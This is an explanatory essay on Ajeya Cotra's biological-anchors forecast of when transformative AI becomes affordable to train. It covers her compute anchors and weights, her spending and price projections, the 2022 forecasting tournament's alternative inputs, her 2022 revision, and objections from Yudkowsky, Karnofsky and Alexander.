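10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Cotra's own medians are lower, at about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium and 10³⁸ for long. She combines probability distributions for each factor, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values. The gap is largest for short horizons, at a factor of twenty, but this is small compared with the millionfold difference that the horizon makes.

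Filan pointed out that a computer doing 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need centuries to complete a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra replied that training can often proceed in parallel. With 100 million data points, for example, a developer might process 100,000 at once and take only a thousand steps in sequence. This works less well for long horizons. If each data point lasts a subjective year, a thousand sequential steps take a thousand subjective years, and the model would have to run a thousand times faster than a person to finish in one calendar year. People could then supervise only a tiny part of its training. Cotra was unsure whether training could be fast enough for the longest horizons she considered.

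### How long the horizon has to be

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts from how much faster people learn than models do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas a professional player needs a few years. GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. A single model that made the economy grow ten times faster would have to learn unfamiliar jobs, or new fields of research, about as efficiently as people do.

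Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples. In decades of use, it had not become dramatically better at learning from little data, so Cotra doubted that researchers would soon write a learning procedure as efficient as a person's. She expected them to use meta-learning instead, training a model until it develops its own efficient way of learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals, whose generations lasted months or years. If it takes that long to see which of two similar animals learns better, it might take as long to compare two versions of a model.

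By 2020 meta-learning had not achieved much, and no model had clearly shown that it could learn to do something that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn. Cotra checked whether her formula could explain this. She imagined a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and a running compute of 10¹¹ FLOP/s, between that of a bee and that of a mouse:

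10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(She prints 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but her answer is correct for 3 × 10⁹.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a more cautious price than the V100's hardware cost alone would suggest, this comes to $200 million. Unsurprisingly, nobody had paid that much for a model that learns video games. The failures of meta-learning are therefore compatible with long horizons, but they are equally compatible with a deeper flaw in the method.

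There are also several ways in which developers might avoid long horizons:

- They can give feedback early. Adults praise a child for doing homework years before it pays off, and a model can learn in the same way from human ratings or by imitating experts.
- They can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a hard decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in roughly this way.
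- Some short skills extend to longer problems. A model that learns the rules of addition from small numbers can apply them to large ones.
- Long-range skills may be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.
- Some valuable work comes in short episodes anyway. An investor who assesses one start-up after another can get through a case in hours or days.

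Most training would involve a mixture of short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. If 1% of the data points take a year and the rest take seconds, the average is still almost four days. Cotra also modelled a mix of horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the rest goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%. She began her research leaning towards the view that long horizons would dominate and ended it very uncertain.

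Cotra told Filan that she would put a lot more weight on short horizons if a model learned a certain kind of puzzle game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies. In such a game, good players would take an hour to solve each level and would get no score until they solved it.

AI has since provided evidence of roughly this kind. In METR's tests, the best public models now complete 27-hour tasks half the time, and tasks of that length fall in Cotra's medium range. Training a brain-sized network with a medium horizon would cost $30 quadrillion at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so nobody has done it. Either much smaller networks are enough for these tasks, or models can learn them from feedback that comes much sooner than the end of the task. Both possibilities suggest that less compute is needed, at least for software.

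### Childhood, the genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor is the cheapest of the six. It compares training with growing up, which Cotra takes to last about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The initial estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is only about ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra raises it by three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and calls the size of the shift somewhat arbitrary. One reason for the increase is that existing programs need far more experience than a child gets. GPT-3 had about 100 lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar about 10,000. Another is that babies may start with knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like or how objects move. Christiano also briefly compared technology with nature and estimated that things people make take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Cotra thinks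 training a model is more like manufacturing something than operating it.

This anchor is attractive because children learn so much from so little experience. Some people told Cotra that AI could do the same with a well-chosen curriculum, because a model that had mastered the basics would start to learn more efficiently than gradient descent allows. Cotra wasn't convinced, because training a brain-sized network on 10²⁷ FLOP would break sharply with the trend in how much data networks need. By the central values above, training one would take more than 6,000 times as much compute, even with a horizon of one second. To fit the trend, a network trained on 10²⁷ FLOP would have to run on at most a thousandth of the brain's compute and have a horizon of a few seconds. Cotra saw no reason to expect designs that much better than nature's.

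For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the running compute of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but uses far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so she assumes 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte. The idea is that evolution never searched through all possible brains. It searched through compact genomes that build brains, and researchers might manage something similar. Because evolution judged genomes by whole lives, Cotra uses horizons of 1 to 32 years. With a typical horizon of about five years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, the formula gives

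10¹⁶ × 1.7 × 10⁸ × 1,700 × (7.5 × 10⁸)^0.8 ≈ 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Her median, again calculated from full distributions, is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. This is far less than the 10³⁸ FLOP for the long-horizon network, because there are far fewer parameters to train.

Nobody builds networks in which each parameter performs over ten million FLOP a second, as this design would require. Researchers would also need to understand how a genome lays out a brain, or invent an equally good method, and even then gradient descent might not work. Cotra finds a looser reading more plausible, in which the network is ordinary and the genome indicates how much of its training needs a long horizon. But she gives evidence against both readings. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so on this anchor the model that learns video games would need only about 7.5 × 10⁸ data points of an hour each. Training it would cost less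 than $3 million, but nobody had succeeded despite various attempts.

The evolution anchor is the most expensive. Cotra adds up the computation of all the nervous systems in the history of animals, beginning about 600 million years ago, or very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. There are about 10²¹ nematodes alive at a time, and she assumes that each one's nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP/s:

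10²¹ nematodes × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The 7 billion people alive in 2020, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, together compute at about the same rate as the worms, but for most of that time there were far fewer people or none.

An AI project would need this much compute only if gradient descent and human design were hardly better than natural selection, which is a very pessimistic assumption. Evolution wastes computation, since populations are as large as their habitat allows and an animal can fail to reproduce through bad luck. Existing programs also do much better than this anchor suggests. AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than evolution did in a second, so by this standard it should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

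Cotra still kept the median at 10⁴¹, because she had spent the least time on this anchor and might have missed some of the computation in evolution, such as any that came before true neurons. But she gave the distribution a long tail towards lower values.

### The evidence from what companies had not built

Some of these distributions gave non-negligible probability to very small compute requirements. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, a company could have trained a transformative model for about $1 million, the cost of AlphaStar. Cotra thought someone would already have done so in that case, or would at least have built models that were making a huge economic difference. The argument resembles the efficient-market hypothesis in finance, which implies that people don't leave large, obvious profits untaken for long.

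She therefore cut all the distributions at the low end. Requirements below 10²³ FLOP got a probability of about zero. Above 10²⁷ FLOP, which she estimated would have cost about $30 billion in 2020, she made no change. Between the two, the share of the original probability that she kept rises steadily with each order of magnitude:

| Requirement | Share of original probability kept |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 0% |
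| 10²⁴ FLOP | 25% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 75% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100% |

The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other anchors lost less than 5%. After Cotra rescaled the remaining probability, the lifetime median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. She also took the lost probability as a reason to give the lifetime anchor less weight. With weights like her final ones, the cut affects only about three to seven percentage points of the total probability, but that portion would have put TAI within a few years.

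People who expected TAI within about five years told Cotra that she trusted markets too much and was ruling out their view in advance. She partly accepted the second objection. Her definition of a 2020 requirement also weakens the argument. It includes methods that researchers would have needed another two to five years to design, and no company could have used those in 2020. Investors might have anticipated these methods and put more money into AI beforehand, but that would have taken a lot of foresight.

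Cotra also argued against the lifetime anchor because technology usually improves fairly continuously. If the small amount of compute the anchor implies were enough to train transformative AI, annual economic growth could jump tenfold without passing through the rates in between.

### The weights and the combined distribution

Each anchor's weight is the probability that it best describes the least compute needed to train transformative AI, not the probability that its approach would work. Cotra thinks a long-horizon network would very probably work given enough compute, but gives that anchor a weight of only 15% because an approach that needs less compute is likely to work too.

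| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these suffices | Higher | 10% | 100% |

Cotra worked partly from cumulative probabilities. She first put a 90% chance on evolution's compute or less being enough, then an 80% chance on the compute for a long-horizon network or less being enough. The long-horizon estimate rests on what she considers ordinary or slightly cautious assumptions, with no shortcuts to long-range skills. It also implies that the models of 2020 should have been a little more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which seemed about right to her. She could understand someone lowering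 the 80% to about a third, but not much further.

Within the 80%, Cotra favoured medium horizons. She thought feedback over hours or days could teach a network to do much more valuable work than feedback over seconds, and that shortcuts would probably reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude rather than five or six. Short horizons got 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training. The long-horizon network got the remaining 15%.

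Epoch AI's summary gives a weight of 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones, the reverse of Part 3 of Cotra's report, where she derives the weights. Some of the summary's medians also differ from hers, such as 10³² FLOP for short horizons and 10³⁷ FLOP for long ones. Epoch AI may have used another version, since Cotra had warned in her post *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux".

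Cotra combines the anchors by multiplying each distribution by its weight and adding the results. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. The overall median should therefore be near the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later post about this part of her model, remembered the median as 10³⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a run of that size would have cost about a thousand times the world's economic output in 2020.

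The weights are the most subjective part of the estimate, and Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about them. As a check, she tried giving all the anchors equal weight. This hardly changed the median or the probability of reaching the requirement within thirty years. But the probabilities for the next five and ten years were quite different, and Open Philanthropy cared most about the near term.

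A 2022 forecasting tournament produced alternative figures for other parts of Cotra's model, but not for the distribution of training compute requirements. Hadshar describes the model as very sensitive to this distribution in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. If the compute requirement is low enough, TAI could come very soon even under the tournament's much more cautious forecasts of spending and chip prices.

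Cotra assigns the last 10% to the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough with 2020 algorithms. She would accept 25% but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Evolution's compute was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford, and she doubted that even experts could confidently say what such a large training run would fail to do. In Part 3 she assumes that if that much compute is not enough, there will be no TAI this century. She told Filan that in her model this share shrinks from 10% in 2020 to 3% by 2100, as a rough allowance for breakthroughs.

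## Cotra's projection of what a training project could afford

A training run of 10³⁵ FLOP would have cost far more than anyone could pay in 2020, so Cotra's date depends on how quickly the required training becomes affordable. She projected spending on a single run, the price of compute and algorithmic efficiency from 2025 to 2100, with a limit on each, and got a median date of 2052. She gave these projections much less attention than the compute requirement.

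### Spending on one run

AlphaStar's $1 million training run was the most expensive that anyone had published by 2020, though Cotra guessed that companies had already spent $2 million to $8 million on unpublished ones. She expected a run costing $80 million by the end of 2021 and one costing $1 billion in 2025. She thought companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that earned them little.

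For 2040, Cotra estimated how much a company could raise if it had a real chance of training a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and large technology companies were typically worth about ten times their cash. A company worth $1 trillion might borrow 10% to 50% of its value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. The project would also have to pay for staff, data and smaller experiments, so Cotra expected its total cost to be two to ten times that of the final training run. That left about $100 billion for the final run.

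Summaries of her model give different doubling times for spending after 2025. Epoch AI gives two years and Hadshar gives 2.5, while Cotra herself wrote "about two years". Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, which Epoch AI rounds down and Hadshar rounds up. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's post and accepted the 2.5-year figure. The examples below use two years, and the slower rate would delay their crossing dates by only a year or two.

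Cotra capped spending on the final training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Cotra supposed that a country would make a somewhat larger effort for transformative AI, spending 1% of GDP a year for five years, or about 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the run would cost about 1% of one year's GDP.

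Cotra considered tying the cap to world output instead, since the companies involved are multinational. But she would then have wanted a smaller percentage, because coordinating across the world is harder than coordinating within one country.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts the cap at $233 billion, based on US GDP in 2021. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches the cap in 2042, when the cap has grown to about $440 billion. A simple extrapolation of the training costs that Epoch AI had collected would pass $233 billion in 2032. A government might also increase its spending faster than any trend in company spending. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* argues that a US project with a Manhattan-sized or Apollo-sized share of GDP could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027.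 On Cotra's projections, nobody can afford a run of that size until 2035.

### The price of compute

Cotra started from the rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour, and assumed that training would use a third of the chip's rated speed:

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × ⅓ ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. This was a little faster than the trend of the 2010s and a little slower than the older trend known as Moore's law. The recent trend probably reflected diminishing returns in chip-making, but the older one had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware. She therefore did not want to extend the slower trend of a single decade over most of a century.

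She also expected a one-time, sixfold gain within five to ten years from designing chips specifically for deep learning. Moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of a chip's cost, and keeping memory closer to the processors could cut the total cost by a factor of three. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic could provide another factor of two. For later decades she relied on technologies that were still speculative, such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits.

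Cotra's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, 2.5 million times the 2025 figure. She had little confidence in any of these numbers, especially those for years after 2040. She had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts, and she said that of all the estimates in her report, her price forecasts were the "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

### Algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's main source on efficiency was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The compute needed to match it had halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected efficiency to improve more slowly for a transformative model. Researchers can work directly on an image-recognition benchmark, but they cannot test whether a new method reduces the compute needed to train a model that does not exist yet.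 Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

She therefore lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and limited how far each requirement could fall:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short-horizon network | 3 years | 100-fold |
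| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium-horizon network | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long-horizon network | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra assumed slower progress and tighter limits on it for anchors with low requirements. She reasoned that if 2020 methods were already close to good enough, researchers would have less waste left to remove.

Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress are low for a forecast that runs to 2100. Image recognition had become 44 times as efficient in seven years, but she limits the improvement for short-horizon networks to a hundredfold over eighty years. They would reach that limit in just over four years at the threefold yearly gain that Astral Codex Ten estimates. Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of her model.

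### Two worked examples

Take a requirement of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Epoch AI's figure for a short-horizon network and ten times Cotra's own median. It halves every three years, so by 2025 it has fallen to 3.2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A run costing $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar then provides 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap is 4.9 orders of magnitude, and it closes by 0.15 a year through spending, 0.12 through prices and 0.10 through algorithms:

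years after 2025 = 4.9 ÷ (0.15 + 0.12 + 0.10) ≈ 13

The crossing therefore comes in 2038, when a run costs about $100 billion, well below the cap.

The second example is the medium-horizon median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which halves every two years. The table shows both requirements, with each trend stopping abruptly when it reaches its limit.

| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Requirement, from 10³² | Requirement, from 3 × 10³⁴ |
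|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 10³¹ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $470 billion (capped) | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The larger requirement falls to its efficiency limit of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2040, and spending reaches the cap in 2042. After that, affordable compute grows almost entirely because compute gets cheaper, and it meets the requirement in 2043. The larger requirement starts 300 times as high as the first but becomes affordable just five years later, partly because Cotra assumes faster algorithmic progress for it.

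The limits matter much more for a long-horizon network, which needs 10³⁸ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. A project could afford that in 2050 without the limits and in 2062 with them.

In Cotra's model, each quantity grows at a nearly constant rate at first and slows gradually as it approaches its limit, so the limits begin to affect the dates somewhat earlier than they do in the table.

### The median of 2052

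For each year, Cotra compares a single estimate of the compute a project could afford with her full distribution for the compute needed to train a transformative model, lowered to account for algorithmic progress. This gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 that a project could afford to train such a model. The probability passes 50% in 2052.

Growth after 2050 is low because of the limits. Spending at the cap in 2100 would be about $2.4 trillion, which would buy 2.4 × 10³⁶ FLOP at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. That is just above the evolution anchor's median after the largest reduction Cotra allows, so nearly half of that anchor's probability is still on compute requirements larger than a project could afford.

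Even with enough compute, unreliable models or new regulation could delay transformative AI. But developers could also find a route that needs less compute, such as a system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, yet still transforms the economy. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancel out around the middle of the century, and rounded her median for transformative AI to 2050. She thought her forecasting model's probabilities were probably too high for the near future, when researchers would have had little time to find such routes, and too low for later decades.

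Because affordable compute is a single figure in each year, the 8% for 2030 includes no uncertainty about spending or prices. Cotra dealt with that by running the model again with more aggressive and more conservative inputs. For instance, the most expensive run of 2025 costs $300 million in her conservative version. In the 2020 draft, the medians she considered plausible ranged from 2040 to 2080. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, citing the last part of her report, gives 2090 as the later date:

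| Version | TAI by 2036 | TAI by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | 2040 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |

The probability for 2036 varies far more than the probability for 2100.

### The tournament's inputs

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on various catastrophic risks. Some of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, so Hadshar and the institute replaced those inputs with the superforecasters' median answers and kept Cotra's distribution of requirements.

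| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
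| Median date for TAI | 2050 | About 2090 |

Growth in spending made the most difference. If the cost of the most expensive training run started at $35 million and doubled every 8.4 years, it would reach about $300 million in 2050, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. Many of the forecasters had taken current costs and applied a modest multiplier. They argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that language models were running out of text to learn from. Cotra had instead started from what companies could raise if the potential payoff was large enough.

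The tournament's price forecasts differ from Cotra's partly because the questions were different. The tournament forecasters were asked for a chip's retail price at release, but big companies pay less, and Cotra also counted improvements specific to machine learning. One team also reported that five of its eight forecasters had used an outdated list of chip prices, and some of them predicted future prices higher than those already on offer.

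The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about how fast algorithms would improve, but their question was only about image recognition. Hadshar slowed their rate by a factor of 1.7, roughly the adjustment Cotra had made to her own data, and the results hardly changed. This is to be expected with limits as tight as Cotra's, since faster progress only reaches them sooner.

The superforecasters' 90% range for their inputs gives medians from about 2065 to beyond 2100. Only the experts' most aggressive inputs produced a higher probability than Cotra's, 51% by 2050. Those experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and climate change, because too few AI experts answered for Hadshar to analyse them separately.

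By 2023, training costs had passed what the superforecasters predicted for 2024, and compute was already cheaper than they had predicted. The slow growth rates they predicted therefore deserve less weight than their forecasting records might suggest.

The superforecasters also did not believe the results of a model that used their own inputs. The model gives a 35% chance that transformative AI (TAI) is affordable by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by that year, defined as economic growth of more than 15% in a single year, was 3.75%. They gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent because the probability can't be lower for the later date, so they had probably not thought hard about either number. Still, the gap between 35% and 3.75% is wide enough to suggest that most of them rejected Cotra's method or her estimates of the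 compute required, as well as her forecasts of spending.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022, while the tournament was still running, Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. She gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. By her own account, her 2020 estimate for 2036 was 15%.

Most of the change came from Cotra lowering the requirement from a model that matches a remote worker at almost everything to one that automates AI research. Cotra reasoned that the resulting automated researchers could quickly develop the other capabilities. If people would need ten years to get from a certain point to an AI scientist, automated researchers that sped up the field tenfold would get there in one. A model that automates a single field could also be smaller than one that automates every field.

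This lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra still saw little evidence that developers could cheaply train a model to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. But a coding model could speed up AI research without that ability, because it can learn from a huge supply of existing code and its tasks resemble its training data. She gave significant weight to a new possibility, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second instead of the 32 seconds at the middle of her short range.

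She also corrected her price of compute for 2020. Nvidia's A100, released late that year, provided two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Big companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third:

2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

So a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed. In the example with a requirement of 10³² FLOP, this change alone moves the crossing date from 2038 to 2035. Cotra left the halving time at 2.5 years, but she now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and AI to automate some of the research. Her original model had treated progress in chips and algorithms as a fixed trend.

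Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks. But the fall in technology shares made a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem a little less likely. DeepMind's Chinchilla study also suggested that a network of a given size should train on more data than Cotra had assumed, which raises the cost of training a brain-sized network. One reader objected that finding a more efficient way to train models should bring TAI closer. It does if the target is a certain level of performance, but Cotra's method fixes the size of the network first.

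Other readers noticed that her new probabilities rise by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year over the following decade. Cotra replied that spending could grow quickly at first because it started low. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, she said, training runs would already cost tens of billions of dollars, and companies would find it much harder to keep increasing their budgets.

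## Objections to using biology to estimate compute, and the replies

Cotra's 2022 revision changed her numbers but not her method. Some critics reject the method because they think we can learn little from brains or evolution about how much computation a machine needs. Others accept it but doubt particular steps. AI progress since 2020 has settled some of these disputes.

### The twenty-watt argument

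Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), objects to the whole approach. He presents his case as an imaginary conversation with forecasters from several decades. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, but human-level AI did not arrive. Around 2006 someone online added up the computation in evolution, got about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. Cotra's report came next. Each forecaster thought the last one had measured the wrong biological quantity, but Yudkowsky thinks they all made the same mistake of basing their forecasts on such quantities.

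Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips use computation in such different ways that comparing the amounts is useless, as it is for energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. He thinks comparing computation seems more reasonable than comparing energy only because we know less about how brains compute.

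Computation is still a better quantity than power for comparing brains and machines, even if a machine turns out to need far more or far less computation than a brain. Models have become more capable as developers have trained them with more computation, but using more electricity to do the same computation does not make a model more capable.

The method also assumes that human designs are about as far behind nature in AI as they are in other technologies. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepted a loose version of this, along with the assumption that compute reliably drives progress. He concluded only that Cotra's report should change a reader's views at least a little.

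A defender of the report, replying to Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, said that people had tried this kind of reasoning on a few cases with known answers and that it had roughly worked. But the evidence came from an eight-page document. The defender wanted more examples, a fixed rule for choosing what to measure, and a check on whether human designs in 1950 or 2000 were also about equally far behind nature in every field. Without a fixed rule, an analyst can pick whichever comparisons give a plausible answer.

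Yudkowsky also argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, we could not predict a date from it without knowing the IQ needed today. Combining estimates of that number from five methods would not help if all five were nonsense.

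However, if we knew that an IQ of 200 was enough, the law would give a latest date for the danger. Cotra's estimate is useful in the same way if the training she describes would work, even if nobody ever trains a model like that.

### A latest date rather than a likely one

Karnofsky defends the estimate on these grounds, even though he doubts that there will be one giant training run. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, so it can pick out a most likely figure, but Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. He uses it instead to judge which probabilities are defensible:

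| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

He argues that by 2060 compute will be abundant and researchers will have had forty years to solve everything else. He would be mildly surprised if they had not succeeded. He would normally put that probability at 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks a forecast like this carries a burden of proof.

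Yudkowsky answers that the estimate is an upper bound only if the method works at all. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His imaginary opponents then accuse him of inconsistency. If the brain-sized network would work, they argue, new inventions can only make the date earlier, so Cotra's estimate is an upper bound. If it would not work, he cannot also say that her dates are predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates his two claims. He maintains that biology provides very little information about the date, and he thinks for other reasons that Cotra's dates are too late.

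Someone who shares his doubts about deep learning can reach the opposite conclusion about the date. Jennifer Lin, who wrote a critical review of Cotra's report, thinks transformative AI may need a more efficient approach than deep learning, and that the necessary breakthroughs could take well over thirty years. Ahuja and Schmidt argue in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) that new approaches shorten the wait if the methods of 2020 can scale to transformative AI, but that waiting for a new approach may be the main delay if they can't.

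The record since then favours Karnofsky on this point. Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact guess, because nobody has trained a GPT with as many parameters as Cotra's brain-sized network, and today's models also rely on reinforcement learning. But models now manage 27-hour tasks in METR's tests, far beyond what GPT-3 could do, so deep learning has gone much further than Yudkowsky expected.

Karnofsky's limit on early dates has held up less well. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of TAI by 2036 above 50%. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten wrote that current AGI forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so a probability above 50% is now an ordinary view. Cotra's estimate never ruled out that view, because it does not set an earliest date. Karnofsky's limit came from his sense that too many uncertain things would have to happen by 2036.

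### Whether new methods would come first

Yudkowsky expected developers to find a way to build transformative AI with less compute long before they could afford the amount Cotra estimated. She does allow for better algorithms, but treats them as a steady fall in the compute needed for training. He tests this assumption against past systems. At her rates, a network built with 2017 techniques should match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with only about twice the compute. Techniques from 2006 should be enough to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which DeepMind built a decade later.

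He finds both absurd. In 2006 researchers could not train networks with more than a few layers, and extra compute did not help. The next year, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings for Netflix averaged the output of 107 models, because nobody knew how to get the same benefit from training one large model.

Alexander's 2022 essay illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict when spaceships will arrive by extrapolating the size of ships until they are as big as the moon. The trend in ship size may be real, but the scientist has not foreseen the invention of the rocket.

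Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, and others replied that AI software has mostly depended on hardware. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of the argument, researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute fairly soon after they get it. If so, new ideas are necessary but rarely hold up progress for long, and compute is still a good guide to timing. The Go example fits this account too, since researchers in 2006 had little reason to perfect methods they couldn't afford to run.

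Alexander thinks no change as large as the rocket has occurred since 2020. He counts two breaks in the trends. The first, which Cotra knew about, came around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster. The second came around 2024, when the length of the tasks that models could complete began to rise faster, after developers let models use more compute on each answer. He thinks the second is important but too small to count as a new paradigm.

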